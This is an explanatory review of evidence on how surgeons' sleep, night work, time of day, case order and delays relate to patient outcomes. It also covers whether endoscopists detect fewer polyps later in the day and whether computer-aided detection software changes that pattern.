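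Postponing a few high-risk operations could hide the effect of a surgeon's tiredness. If 100 operations have an average risk of 5.87% and five of them carry a risk of 20%, postponing those five lowers the average risk of the remaining 95 to 5.13%. That drop would be enough to offset a 14% increase in risk caused by tiredness. Researchers who adjust for the type of operation and the patient's illnesses will correct for part of this, but a surgeon may know things about a case that are not in the database.

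A hospital assessing whether its present arrangements are safe should count the surgeon's freedom to postpone as part of them, but a surgeon who can't postpone learns less from the average.

Studying emergency operations limits selection, because surgeons can seldom put them off. Researchers used such operations on American Medicare patients to test whether results were worse on the surgeon's birthday, when the surgeon might be distracted. They compared each surgeon's patients on different days and found mortality of 6.9% on birthdays and 5.6% on other days. The confidence interval for the difference was wide, from 0.1 to 2.5 percentage points, so the result could easily be due to chance. If it is real, within-surgeon comparisons can detect the effect of a surgeon's state on a particular day, at least when the effect is large.

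### Watching surgeons in the operating room

Deaths and complications measure a surgeon's performance only indirectly. Quan and colleagues instead sent observers into the operating room. They followed 60 attending surgeons at eight hospitals, who averaged about 15 years' experience after residency. The study included 150 "post-call" operations, which took place on the morning after a surgeon had spent at least two hours on clinical duties between midnight and 7 a.m., and 210 operations on mornings after a night without duty. Caesarean sections and hernia repairs were the most common procedures.

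The surgeons slept an average of 4.98 hours before post-call operations and 6.68 hours before other operations. Two observers attended each operation, a physician and a specialist in human factors (the study of how people work with equipment and each other). Neither knew whether the surgeon was post-call.

Errors were not significantly more frequent post-call, but the study could have detected only a very large increase. The estimated error rate was 3.16 times as high post-call, with an interval from 0.62 to 16.0. Quan and colleagues recorded far fewer errors than they had planned for. The observers may have missed some, because they couldn't always see the surgical field and the physician among them was not a surgeon. The study found no relationship between hours of sleep and errors, although that estimate was also imprecise.

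The human factors observer rated each surgeon's non-technical skills on a four-point scale from poor to good. The biggest difference was in situational awareness, which means noticing and understanding what is happening during the operation. Surgeons earned a "good" rating for it in 81% of operations without night duty and 63% of post-call operations, while "marginal" or "poor" ratings rose from 2% to 13%. "Good" ratings for decision-making fell from 90% to 82%, and those for communication and teamwork from 70% to 61%. Leadership ratings did not change significantly.

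These ratings are some of the best evidence that night work affects surgeons during real operations, and they agree with the laboratory finding that sleep loss impairs detection. But the post-call operations may have been harder. The observers recorded three times as many events related to the procedure's difficulty or complexity in those operations. The comparison of ratings adjusted for hospital and resident involvement but not for these events, and a surgeon struggling with a difficult case may look less aware of everything else. The observers may also have guessed who had been up at night.

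The link with hours of sleep is weaker than the link with night duty. In the fully adjusted analysis, each extra hour of sleep raised the odds of a higher rating for communication and teamwork by 20%. Ratings for situational awareness and decision-making also tended to be higher with more sleep, but these associations were not statistically significant, even though the paper's abstract presents them as findings. Disagreements and misunderstandings within the team became about 20% less frequent with each extra hour of sleep.

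Quan and colleagues also conclude that surgeons compensated for lost sleep by working more slowly, but their figures don't support this. Operating time was not significantly related to hours of sleep, sleep quality or the number of awakenings, only to how alert the surgeons said they had been. A surgeon who rated their alertness 20 points lower on a 100-point scale took about 11 minutes longer, but this difference came mainly from 19 operations on blood vessels. Without them, it was less than two minutes and not significant. The surgeons also rated their alertness after the operation, so a long and difficult case may have made them feel less alert.

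### Irregular sleep and the Lyon cohort

The TopSurgeons research project has measured surgeons' sleep for much longer. *Understanding the influence of human and organizational factors on surgeon performance*, a report on CORDIS, the European Union's research website, describes how the project recruited 45 attending surgeons from 14 departments in four university hospitals in Lyon. They agreed to wear an activity sensor day and night for a year, and a heart monitor in the operating room for five periods of 15 days. The researchers linked these recordings to what happened to the surgeons' patients.

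A June 2026 analysis of this cohort examined "social jet lag", the difference between the midpoint of a person's sleep on workdays and on free days. A surgeon who sleeps from 11 p.m. to 6 a.m. on workdays has a midpoint of 2:30 a.m. If the same surgeon sleeps from 1 a.m. to 9 a.m. on free days, the midpoint moves to 5 a.m., and the social jet lag is two and a half hours. The body clock then has to adjust back and forth as if the surgeon had crossed time zones.

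The analysis included 7,117 operations by 38 surgeons. One patient in five had a major adverse event within 30 days, defined as death in hospital, a long stay in intensive care, another operation or a severe complication. The risk was 1.36 times as high when the surgeon's social jet lag over the previous month was two hours or more as when it was less than one hour (interval 1.04 to 1.69).

Only seven surgeons and 342 operations were in that high-risk group. At the cohort's usual rate, those operations would have had nearly 70 adverse events, so the result depends on about two dozen extra ones. With so few surgeons, some other feature of two or three practices could explain the excess. The researchers adjusted for the patients' risk and used a random effect to allow for surgeons' different baseline risks, but a random effect does not restrict the comparison to the same surgeon at different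 times.

Risk also did not rise steadily with social jet lag. Patients whose surgeon had one to two hours of it did no worse than those whose surgeon had less than one. Day-to-day variation in the midpoint of surgeons' sleep, another measure of irregularity, was not associated with adverse events, although 20 surgeons contributed operations to the most irregular group.

*Surgeon 'social jet lag' poses safety risk for patients* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that surgeons' sleep duration, working hours and number of night shifts did not independently predict patients' outcomes. Some commentators concluded that regular sleep matters more than long sleep. They may be right, but the surgeons slept an average of 6 hours and 37 minutes on workdays, so perhaps too few were badly short of sleep for an effect of duration to show.

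Several recent papers cover the same surgeons and many of the same operations, so they can't count as independent confirmations of one another. The list in TopSurgeons' *On parle du projet…* includes analyses of delays between operations, the surgeon's stress, the first operation of the day, and how well the surgeon and assistant know each other. If researchers tested ten unrelated factors that had no effect, at least one would appear significant at the usual 5% threshold about 40% of the time. Some findings are also surprising, such as the one reported by CORDIS that patients had fewer major complications when the attending surgeon was more stressed.

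A stronger test may come from the project's second phase. Some surgeons joined a programme of coaching, monthly feedback on their results, and training in sleep, stress management and physical activity, while a randomised comparison group did not. The researchers have not finished analysing the data. Even if patients do better, it will be hard to tell how much of the benefit came from better sleep.

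### Do simulators and hospitals really disagree?

Reijmerink and colleagues found that fatigue made performance worse in 39 of 110 studies of real operations (35%), compared with 11 of 24 simulator studies (46%). Of the other real-life studies, 53 found no effect, 9 found better outcomes with fatigue, and 9 had mixed results. The extra effort surgeons make for a real patient might account for the gap, but with only 24 simulator studies, chance alone could easily produce a difference of ten percentage points.

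If fatigue does affect simulator performance more than patient outcomes, surgeons' extra effort is only one possible reason. A simulator can register a few seconds' hesitation or a stray movement that would never show up as a death or readmission. Surgeons on simulators also work alone, whereas in a hospital an assistant, a nurse or an anesthesiologist may notice a mistake in time. The studies differ in how they measured fatigue, too. None of the real-life studies measured it directly, and 86 inferred it from the time of day the operation took place. Thirteen of the simulator studies used validated questionnaires.

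Counting studies is a poor way to decide whether fatigue does harm. A count gives a study of 14 trainees the same weight as one of half a million operations, and it treats a nonsignificant result as evidence of no effect. If fatigue harmed patients in every setting studied, but each study had only a 35% chance of detecting the harm, about 39 of 110 studies would report it, as in the review, and the other 71 would fail to detect it.

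The count can also overstate the harm from fatigue. Patients who have surgery at night are often sicker than those who have it by day, so the worse outcomes in some of the 39 studies may have been due to illness rather than fatigue. Many of the studies also tested a long list of outcomes. The 110 studies included 1,068 outcome measures, and 134 (12.5%) were worse with fatigue. Chance alone would produce about 27 at the usual threshold. The excess suggests that something was wrong in those operations, but it doesn't indicate that the surgeon's tiredness was the cause.

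Pooling the results would give larger studies more weight, but Reijmerink and colleagues judged the studies too different to pool. *Healthcare workers’ sustainable employability in relation to quality of care* cites a meta-analysis by others that found no significant difference in deaths or postoperative complications between sleep-deprived and other surgeons. But pooling can't recover information that the original researchers never collected. If they counted well-rested surgeons as sleep-deprived, the combined estimate, like theirs, will understate any difference between the groups.

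## Do the hour of the day and the order of cases affect outcomes?

Operating at night, in the afternoon and late in a surgeon's own list of cases are three different exposures, but researchers often combine them. *Impact of the period of the day on all-cause mortality* compares artery operations done in the morning with those done in the "afternoon/night". Among 478 urgent and emergency patients, the adjusted risk of death within 30 days was 2.43 times as high in the later group. This result doesn't separate afternoon operations from night ones, or a surgeon's first case from a fifth.

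Patients do somewhat worse after surgery at night, but much of the difference is because they are sicker to begin with. Studies of afternoon surgery disagree, and the differences they find are mostly small. Patients late in a surgeon's list may even do better than the first patient of the day.

### Operations at night

A 2020 meta-analysis covers 40 observational studies and nearly three million patients. The unadjusted odds of death were 47% higher after surgery at night or outside normal hours. In the 18 studies that adjusted for differences between patients, the odds were 16% higher (95% confidence interval 6% to 28%). The reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as low, and they couldn't compare urgent with planned surgery because the studies varied too much.

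Differences in urgency can greatly distort comparisons between day and night surgery. Suppose that 5% of emergency patients and 1% of planned patients die, whatever the hour. If emergencies make up 10% of daytime operations and 80% of night operations, mortality will be 1.4% by day and 4.2% at night, although the hour has no effect. Adjusting for whether a case was an emergency removes most but not all of this distortion, because the emergencies that surgeons operate on at night are usually the ones that can't wait until morning.

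Kelz, Tran and colleagues (2009), in *Time-of-Day Effects on Surgical Outcomes in the Private Sector*, analysed 56,920 general and vascular operations in the United States. After adjustment, the odds of complications were 32% higher for operations that started between 9:30 p.m. and 7:30 a.m. than for those that started first thing in the morning, and emergencies accounted for most of the excess. The odds of death, by contrast, were 75% higher overnight only among patients whose operations were not classed as emergencies. Few such operations start overnight, and those that do may be urgent despite their classification.

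Studies of planned surgery alone disagree on whether the time of day affects mortality. Meewisse, Gribnau and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of time of day on outcomes in elective surgery*, found three studies, with a total of 611,230 patients, in which mortality was higher in the evening or at night. The odds ratios ranged from 1.35 to 3.98. Three other studies, with 142,355 patients, found no difference. Some of the studies in the review did not correct for patients' characteristics.

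Selection can also work in the other direction. Boutera, Dybvik and colleagues (2026), in *After-hours hip fracture surgery*, studied 98,607 Norwegian patients aged 65 or over. Within 30 days, 7.8% of those who had surgery at night had died, compared with 9.6% of those who had it by day. Adjustment narrowed the gap but did not eliminate it (hazard ratio 0.91, interval 0.84 to 0.98). A more likely explanation than a benefit from operating at night is that the hospitals kept their frailest patients for the daytime, when more help was available. Patients in the most severe grades of illness made up 10% of the daytime group and 5.7% of the night group.

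Surgeons in the Norwegian study reported complications during the same share of day, evening and night operations, 2.9%. This is reassuring about night surgery for hip fractures, although it relies on surgeons reporting their own complications. It is less informative about sleepiness, because 65% of the "night" operations took place before midnight.

Whether a study finds that nighttime surgery is riskier can depend on how it defines night. *Nighttime surgery increases complication risk in chronic subdural hematoma* covers 2,860 patients who had surgery to drain old blood from beneath the outer covering of the brain. Moderate to severe complications were more common after nighttime surgery when night on weekdays was defined as midnight to 8 a.m. When the researchers redefined night as 11 p.m. to 6 a.m., or as 8 p.m. to 8 a.m., the association was no longer significant. The body clock's drive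 for wakefulness reaches its weakest point between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m., so a real effect of sleepiness should appear in that window if enough patients had surgery then.

*Night-time versus daytime surgical outcomes in chronic subdural hematomas* compares outcomes for the same condition, using data from a randomised trial that was testing something else. At six months, 94% of the night patients and 86% of the daytime patients had a good functional outcome. The comparison is unadjusted and includes only 99 night patients, so it shows little more than that outcomes after night surgery were not drastically worse.

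Some of the better evidence for a night effect comes from *Association between night time surgery and occurrence of intraoperative adverse events*, in which adverse events occurred during 43.7% of night operations and 36.8% of closely matched daytime ones. Lung complications after surgery did not differ significantly between the matched groups. A modest extra risk at night is therefore plausible, but these studies did not record how long the surgeon had been awake, and a surgeon who came on duty at 8 p.m. may have slept all afternoon.

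### Operations in the afternoon

In 2006 Melanie Wright, a human factors specialist, and colleagues published an analysis of 90,159 operations at Duke University's hospital. They sorted the problems that anesthesia staff had reported into 31 errors, 667 cases of harm and 1,995 other adverse events, according to Duke Health's *Time of Surgery Influences Rate of Adverse Health Events Due to Anesthesia*. The predicted probability of an event in the last group rose from 1% for operations starting at 9 a.m. to 4.2% for those starting at 4 p.m.

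This fourfold rise was in "other" events, about half of which were problems with controlling pain. The category also included changes in blood pressure and faulty equipment. Later writers tend to quote the rise as if it applied to anesthesia problems in general, as in the 2025 review *Impact of the Circadian Rhythm and Seasonal Changes*. With only 31 errors in 90,159 operations, the Duke researchers could learn almost nothing about whether staff made more mistakes in the afternoon. The data also came from voluntary reports, and willingness to report may vary over the day.

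Wright suggested that a low point in the body clock between 3 and 5 p.m. might contribute. But in the two-process model, the clock's drive for wakefulness is rising towards its evening peak by then. Many people feel sleepy after lunch, but the Duke study did not measure alertness.

*Time of day is associated with postoperative morbidity* (2008), a larger study, covers 144,740 non-emergency operations in American veterans' hospitals. It found that the risk of complications rose only at the end of the working day. The adjusted odds of complications were 25% higher for operations that started between 4 and 6 p.m., and 60% higher for those that started between 6 and 11 p.m., than for those that started between 7 a.m. and 4 p.m. Mortality did not differ significantly after adjustment.

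Daniel Sessler and colleagues at the Cleveland Clinic analysed 32,001 elective operations that started between 6 a.m. and 7 p.m. Neither deaths nor complications varied significantly with the hour, according to the International Anesthesia Research Society's *Time of Operation Doesn't Affect Mortality after Surgery* (2011). To check their method, the researchers also looked for an effect of the phase of the moon and, as expected, found none.

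Only about 138 of the Cleveland patients (0.43%) died, too few to rule out a moderate difference in mortality between hours of the day. The result for complications is stronger evidence because more than 4,000 patients (13%) had them. Sessler and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to hospitals unlike theirs, which does high-risk surgery on high-risk patients.

These results may differ from those of the veterans' study because the two studies included different cases. Cleveland Clinic's *Surgery Timing*, which describes the data, explains that urgent operations often take place later in the day without being labelled emergencies, so Sessler and colleagues included only elective operations. The veterans' study excluded emergencies, but it would still have included a patient who came to hospital on Tuesday morning and needed surgery by that evening.

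Other results are mixed. *Association Between the Time of Surgery and the Incidence of Postoperative Nausea-Vomiting* found no difference in nausea and vomiting between morning and afternoon surgery, but cites a study of 247,475 patients in which fewer died after morning operations. *Circadian variation of post-operative complications in lung resection surgery* links operations that start after noon to more lung complications. Mass General, a large academic hospital, found no important difference in outcomes when planned heart surgery started after 3 p.m. Meewisse and colleagues found four studies comparing morning and afternoon surgery, which also showed no difference, but the studies had only 3,277 patients in total. At the Cleveland death rate, about 14 of those patients would have died.

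### The patient's body clock

Patients have body clocks too, and *Daytime variation of perioperative myocardial injury in cardiac surgery* (2017) tested whether their hearts withstand surgery better in the afternoon. During aortic valve replacement, the heart muscle temporarily loses its normal blood supply, and both the interruption and the return of blood can injure it.

In Lille, the researchers first matched 298 patients who had the operation in the morning with 298 similar patients who had it in the afternoon. Over the next 500 days, the afternoon group had half the rate of major cardiac events, which were death from cardiovascular causes, heart attack and admission for heart failure (hazard ratio 0.50, interval 0.32 to 0.77). They then randomly assigned another 88 patients to morning or afternoon surgery. Troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood, was 21%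 lower in the afternoon group.

Laboratory work supports an explanation based on the patient's body clock rather than the surgeon. Morning and afternoon samples of human heart muscle differed in how well they tolerated a loss of oxygen in a dish, where a surgeon's alertness could not affect them. A body-clock protein, Rev-Erbα, was most active in the morning samples, and in mouse hearts, blocking it or deleting its gene reduced the injury.

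The benefit to patients is less certain. Cochrane's *Does the time of day when heart surgery is performed influence patient outcomes?*, a 2026 review, found only one randomised trial, apparently the one from Lille. No patients died in hospital, and there was no clear difference in heart attacks. The evidence for a halved rate of cardiac events therefore comes only from the matched comparison, where the surgeon or the patient's condition may have influenced who had surgery in the morning.

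*Daytime variation of in-hospital mortality and low cardiac output syndrome* covers 16,534 heart operations on children. Among morning patients, 14.2% died in hospital or had a heart that pumped too weakly afterwards, compared with 8.6% of afternoon patients. The odds were 75% higher in the morning before adjustment but only 19% higher after it, so the morning patients had evidently been at greater risk before surgery.

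### The first operation of the day

A morning operation is often also the surgeon's first of the day. In *Influence of the Surgeon's First Operation of the Day on Patient Outcomes*, Dagnino, Polazzi and colleagues (2025) examined order directly by adding up how long each surgeon had already operated that day before each new case. Their analysis covered 7,979 elective operations by 44 attending surgeons in the Lyon cohort. Of these, 3,838 were the surgeon's first operation of the day.

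| Outcome | First operation | Later operations | Adjusted relative risk, later against first (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any major adverse event | 20.7% | 12.5% | 0.85 (0.76–0.95) |
| Major complication | 19.3% | 11.7% | 0.86 (0.76–0.97) |
| Unplanned reoperation | 6.5% | 3.4% | 0.78 (0.63–0.97) |
| Extended intensive care | 3.7% | 1.2% | 0.69 (0.49–0.98) |
| Death | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.65 (0.33–1.28) |

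Even patients whose surgeon had already operated for more than 90 minutes had fewer adverse events than first patients (relative risk 0.86). If surgeons' fatigue built up over the day and harmed patients, later operations should have gone worse. Dagnino and colleagues suggest that surgeons need to warm up, as athletes do, and that they do so on the first patient of the day. They propose a room near the operating theatres where surgeons could practise on a simulator before they start.

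The competing explanation is that surgeons put their hardest case first. In Lyon they clearly tended to. First operations lasted 125 minutes on average and later ones 72, and first patients had more illnesses. Nearly two thirds of heart and chest operations came first in the list, compared with 42% of operations in orthopaedics, urology and gynecology. (The habit isn't universal. *Allocating operating room time in orthopaedic trauma* cites a survey in which eye surgeons preferred to begin with straightforward cases and leave the complex ones until last.)

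When Dagnino and colleagues adjusted for the differences they could measure, the gap in adverse events fell from 8.2 percentage points to 3.1. A modest difference in unmeasured difficulty could account for the rest. Suppose that some feature absent from the records, such as dense scarring that the surgeon expects from an earlier operation, doubles the risk. If 30% of first cases and 10% of later ones have it, the relative risk for later cases is 1.10 ÷ 1.30, or 0.85, the same as the adjusted result.

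Two details of the Lyon data also fit the scheduling explanation better than the warm-up one. Risk kept declining from the first case through the fourth, as it would if surgeons ordered their cases from hardest to easiest, whereas a warm-up should bring most of its benefit early. First cases carried extra risk mainly when the surgeon's list began before noon. If a lack of warm-up were the cause, first cases in the afternoon should carry extra risk too, though a surgeon who has spent the morning on other clinical work may be more awake.

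However, first cases tended to have worse outcomes at every level of complexity, and the difference was larger among short operations. This fits a warm-up effect, since a surgeon who needs 20 minutes to settle in spends a larger share of a short operation doing so. The evidence leans towards scheduling as the explanation, but not by enough to dismiss a warm-up effect.

If scheduling explains the result, the study is also poor evidence that surgeons don't tire, because easier cases later in the day could hide a real decline in performance. Dagnino and colleagues cite a study of coronary bypass surgery in which later operations had worse outcomes when surgeons operated on the beating heart, a technically difficult method, but not when they used a heart-lung machine. Some colonoscopy studies also find that doctors detect fewer polyps as they work through their list of patients.

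### Does warming up make surgeons better or only faster?

The largest study of list order, *Operating list composition and surgical performance* (Pike, Mushtaq and colleagues, 2018), measured operating time but not complications. It analysed 255,757 procedures by experienced consultants in 38 private British hospitals. When a surgeon did the same procedure a second time in a list, it took 6.2% less time than the first. Switching to a different procedure added 6.5% to the operating time. On a one-hour operation, either effect is about four minutes. Pike and colleagues saw no sign that surgeons slowed down after many repetitions.

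Part of the apparent saving may not be real. Pike and colleagues matched first and second procedures by the type of operation and the patient's age and general health, but not by surgeon. Only surgeons who do several hernia repairs in one list can contribute a second repair, and they probably do more repairs overall and are faster at them. The rest of the team also has the right instruments to hand by the second case.

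*Effects of preoperative surgeon warm-up in video-assisted thoracoscopic surgery lobectomy* found that warming up reduced neither operating time nor complications in keyhole removals of part of a lung. All the patients had the same surgeon, so differences in speed between surgeons could not affect the result, but other surgeons might still benefit. Dagnino and colleagues likewise found no clear disadvantage for first patients in heart and chest surgery. Randomly assigning surgeons to a short simulator session before their first case would test whether warming up helps without changing the order of patients.

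### Delays between cases

Surgeons also spend much of their day waiting. *Influence of a surgeon's exposure to operating room turnover delays* (Pasquer, Cordier and colleagues, 2024) studied 8,844 elective operations in the same Lyon hospitals over the same 14 months. Patients had more major adverse events when their operation started over an hour late (21.6% against 14.4%) or when the surgeon had waited over an hour since the previous case (13.9% against 5.3%). After adjustment, the rate was 12.1% with either kind of delay and 8.9% with neither (relative risk 1.37, interval 1.06 to 1.85).

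Pasquer and colleagues propose that waiting irritates surgeons and impairs their work. A pause might also undo any benefit of warming up. But the wait ran from closing one patient to making the first cut in the next, so it included anesthetising and preparing the next patient, which takes longer for a complicated operation. Waits exceeded an hour in 71% of eligible cases, and many of the operations that followed more quickly may have been simple. The stress explanation is also hard to reconcile with the finding from the same cohort that patients had fewer complications when the surgeon was more stressed.

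### What else changes during the day

A study that compares clock times compares whole hospitals at different hours. The following also change, whether or not the surgeon is tired:

- **Staff.** In the Norwegian hip fracture study, the surgeon had less than three years' experience in 25% of night operations and 11% of daytime ones, among those for which experience was recorded. Mass General's doctors thought that the resources of a large academic hospital might explain why late heart operations went well there.
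- **Handovers.** At Duke, anesthesia teams usually changed between 4 and 6 p.m., close to the peak in reported events. Delays for test results, transport and rooms also increased in the late afternoon.
- **Case mix.** Urgent cases drift towards the evening and night, while many surgeons put their most demanding planned operation first.
- **The patient's physiology.** Besides the body clock, a patient who has surgery at 4 p.m. may have fasted and worried since morning. The 2025 review of heart procedures suggests that this could cancel out any advantage of operating in the afternoon.

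## Do endoscopists find fewer polyps later in the day, and does AI help?

Some studies find that endoscopists, the doctors and nurses who examine the gut with a camera, detect fewer polyps late in the day, but others do not. The largest studies show a small decline or none. AI software that marks suspected polyps raises detection on average, but results conflict on whether its benefit grows or shrinks as the day goes on.

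### Colonoscopy as a test of attention

In a colonoscopy, the endoscopist pushes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly withdraws it while searching the video for polyps, some of which appear in only a few frames. The endoscopist may repeat this search many times a day, and a pathologist examines the tissue they remove. A polyp count is a fairly direct record of what the clinician noticed, whereas deaths and complications after surgery depend on much besides the surgeon's attention.

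The usual measure of polyp detection is the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, a polyp that can turn into cancer. *Assessment of the Role of Artificial Intelligence* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which each extra percentage point of ADR was associated with a 3% lower risk of cancer appearing between scheduled colonoscopies. That research compared endoscopists with different overall rates, so it doesn't show that a patient examined at 4 p.m. is at more risk than one the same endoscopist examined at 9 a.m.

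An endoscopist can miss a polyp because the camera never shows it, for instance when it lies behind a fold, or because they overlook it on screen. In *A computer-aided system improves the performance of endoscopists in detecting colorectal polyps*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) focused on polyps visible on screen. Experts reviewed recordings of 1,293 colonoscopies at three Chinese centres and counted the polyps they could see. Endoscopists had overlooked 28% of them when working without software and 15% when working with it. Between 10 a.m. and noon, they overlooked 40% without it and 12.5% with it.

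Endoscopists found a polyp in 51% of patients without the software and 53% with it. The rates were this close partly because the group without the software happened to include more patients with polyps. Rates like the ADR therefore depend on which patients are examined that day as well as on how well the endoscopist searches.

### Detection through the day

Early studies suggested a steep decline in polyp detection over the day. In 2011 research that Lu and colleagues cite, detection fell 4.6% with each hour, which would add up to nearly a third over eight hours.

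Larger studies found a much smaller decline, or none. *Adenoma Detection Rate Falls at the End of the Day* (Marcondes, Gourevitch and colleagues, 2018) analysed 86,624 colonoscopies by 131 physicians. The adenoma detection rate was 29.9% for a physician's first four colonoscopies of the day, 30.2% for the fifth to eighth and 27.2% from the ninth onwards. *Endoscopist Fatigue Estimates and Colonoscopic Adenoma Detection in a Large Community-Based Setting* (Lee, Jensen and colleagues, 2017) found no decline in 76,445 colonoscopies. The odds of finding an adenoma in the afternoon were 0.99 times the odds in the morning (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.03), and the number of earlier procedures made no difference either.

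These two results are compatible. The gastroenterologists in the study by Lee and colleagues did a median of six procedures a day, so at least half of their working days ended before the point where Marcondes and colleagues saw a drop.

Other studies also found no decline, or even an increase. *Colonoscopic polyp detection rate is stable throughout the workday* reports that detection did not decline in evening sessions either. *Proximal Sessile Serrated Adenomas Are More Prevalent in Caucasians* cites an analysis of more than 100,000 screening colonoscopies in which endoscopists were 1.14 times as likely to find advanced lesions in the afternoon as in the morning.

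Comparing half-day with full-day work helps separate the effect of the endoscopist's fatigue from that of the time of day. Gurudu and colleagues reported in 2011 that endoscopists who worked all day had an adenoma detection rate (ADR) of 26.1% in the morning and 21.0% in the afternoon. In *Adenoma detection rate is not influenced by the time of day*, Lei, Wang and colleagues reported that the rate did not fall when a different endoscopist took over for the afternoon. Because the time of day was the same in both arrangements, the difference suggests that the decline comes from the hours already worked.

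*Adenoma detection rate is not influenced by full day blocks* did not find that working the morning lowered detection in the afternoon. The afternoon adenoma detection rate was 35% for endoscopists who had also worked the morning and 32% for those who had not. The odds ratio was 1.1 (interval 0.8 to 1.5). The drop Gurudu and colleagues found corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.75, just below that interval. Lu and colleagues also cite studies in which detection stayed steady under lighter schedules, such as three-hour shifts or six patients in four hours.

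### Tired or in a hurry?

Marcondes and colleagues suspect that endoscopists rush at the end of the day. Average withdrawal time, the time spent drawing the camera back out, fell from 11.6 minutes for the first colonoscopy to 9.6 for the ninth. But it fell steadily from the start of the day, while the ADR did not drop until after the eighth colonoscopy. If rushing is the cause, it seems to lower the ADR only once withdrawal time falls below a certain point. Endoscopists may also rush because they are tired.

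A 2020 study by Columbia University's medical centre, *Delays in colonoscopy start time are associated with reductions in adenoma detection*, links late starts to a lower ADR in screening patients. This provides some support for time pressure as an explanation, because an endoscopist who is running late has a reason to hurry even when not tired. However, patients who wait longer may also have a less clean bowel by the time the examination begins.

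Withdrawal time and adenoma detection are closely related, and each affects the other. In *Is there a “weekend effect” in adenoma detection rate?*, endoscopists found adenomas in 6.7% of the weekday examinations with the shortest withdrawals and 48.1% of those with the longest. Part of that gap exists because removing a polyp takes time. In the study by Lei and colleagues, withdrawal took about two minutes longer when the endoscopist found an adenoma, but only one minute longer after the researchers subtracted the time spent taking tissue.

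### Three studies of computer-aided detection

Computer-aided detection (CADe) software draws a box on the live image around anything that resembles a polyp. Across 44 randomised trials, the adenoma detection rate (ADR) was 44.7% with CADe and 36.7% without it, according to Inside Precision Medicine. The gain in routine practice may be smaller. The ADR rose by 4.2 percentage points at American veterans' hospitals that received the devices and fell by 0.7 points at those still waiting for them (Dominitz, Gawron and colleagues, 2026, *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*).

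If tired endoscopists overlook more polyps, CADe should help most late in the day. Three studies that tested this reached different answers:

- Lu and colleagues reanalysed two randomised trials from Wuhan with 1,780 patients. They compared the earlier and later hours of each half-day, so "late" means either 11 a.m. to 1 p.m. or 3 to 5 p.m.
- Lagström, Bräuner and colleagues (2025), in *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, studied 795 patients at four Danish centres, which switched CADe on and off in alternating two-week periods. This made the trial "quasi-randomised", because the calendar decided who got CADe.
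- Huang, Michal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, analysed 1,700 colonoscopies in Montreal by their position in the endoscopist's day. They have reported the result only as a conference abstract.

| Study | Comparison | ADR without software | ADR with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Early → late in each half-day | 13.7% → 5.7% | 23.0% → 22.1% |
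| Lagström and colleagues | Before → after noon | 46.7% → 46.3% | 57.7% → 61.9% |
| Huang and colleagues | First three → fourth to seventh | 39.4% → 40.9% | 49.9% → 39.9% |

In Wuhan, the AI software appeared to prevent a steep decline in detection later in the day. In Denmark, detection did not decline without the software, and using it added 11.0 points before noon and 15.6 after. In Montreal, detection was also stable without the software. Using it raised detection by about ten points early on, but that gain was gone by the fourth patient.

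### Why do the results differ?

The Wuhan result doesn't isolate the effect of CADe, because Lu and colleagues pooled patients examined with CADe alone, with a second system that monitored how fast the endoscopist withdrew the camera and warned of blind spots, or with both. With the second system alone, the ADR was 19.5% early and 20.0% late. With both, it rose from 27.8% to 35.4%. With CADe alone, it fell from 25.3% to 14.7%. That fall was not statistically significant in a group of 268 patients, but in percentage points it is about as large as the one in Montreal. So the two studies don't really contradict each other about CADe, although they disagree about what happens without it.

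The baseline rates also differ greatly. The patients in Wuhan averaged about 49 years old and those in Denmark about 64, and adenomas become more common with age. In the first of the two Wuhan trials, all six endoscopists had only one to three years' experience. The late ADR of 5.7% was 15 patients out of 263, so a few more detections would have changed it noticeably.

A low baseline ADR might leave more room for CADe to help. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Colorectal Cancer Screening* notes that four of five studies in which CADe made no difference had a baseline ADR of at least 36%. However, Dominitz and colleagues found no relationship between endoscopists' baseline rates and the effect of CADe. Baseline rates also can't easily explain why the results from Denmark and Montreal differed. Both groups had high rates, and the Danish endoscopists, whose baseline was higher, kept their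 gain in the afternoon.

Chance is a more plausible explanation for the larger afternoon gain in the Danish study. The gain was 4.6 points larger after noon than before noon, but a rough calculation from the published numbers gives an interval from about 10 points smaller to 19 points larger. The CADe group also had a larger share of patients returning after an earlier polyp (22% against 14%), which may have inflated the overall gain. No room in Lagström and colleagues' centres handled more than seven colonoscopies a day, so they could not test the long lists on which Marcondes and colleagues saw a decline.

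The Montreal result is also uncertain. The fall with CADe was statistically significant on its own, but the claim that CADe changes the pattern depends on comparing that fall with the slight rise in the unassisted group. By the same kind of calculation, the two changes differ by 11.5 points, with an interval from about 24 points to just below zero. CADe also added 0.27 adenomas per colonoscopy in early procedures and 0.11 in later ones, but the interval for the later figure runs from −0.09 to 0.31, which includes the early gain. The benefit may have shrunk rather than disappeared.

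The abstract does not explain why some endoscopists or patients had CADe and others did not, and only endoscopists with longer lists could contribute a fifth or sixth case. If these endoscopists or their patients were different in the CADe group, that could cause a decline even if no one got tired.

Simple rushing is an unlikely cause of Huang and colleagues' result, because they adjusted for withdrawal time. In Wuhan, too, the unassisted ADR fell from 17.5% to 7.1% among examinations with a withdrawal of at least six minutes. But withdrawal time is a crude measure of care, since an endoscopist can linger over one stretch of bowel and hurry through the next.

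Two smaller studies add little evidence. Lei and colleagues found an ADR of 36% in the morning and 35% in the afternoon with CADe, and concluded that CADe could eliminate the effect of afternoon fatigue. But they had no unassisted group, so their study can't show whether ADR would have fallen in the afternoon without CADe. Vilkoite, Tolmanis and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of an Artificial Intelligence Method of Improving the Diagnosis*, randomised 400 patients in Riga. Combining results from the study's two endoscopists gives a gain of about 8 points in the morning and 11 in the afternoon. This pattern is similar to the Danish one but could easily be due to chance.

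### Alert fatigue

Huang and colleagues propose that endoscopists in Montreal had alert fatigue, in which people who receive many alerts gradually stop responding to them. They inferred this from the falling detection rate. The abstract does not report the number of alerts or how endoscopists responded to them.

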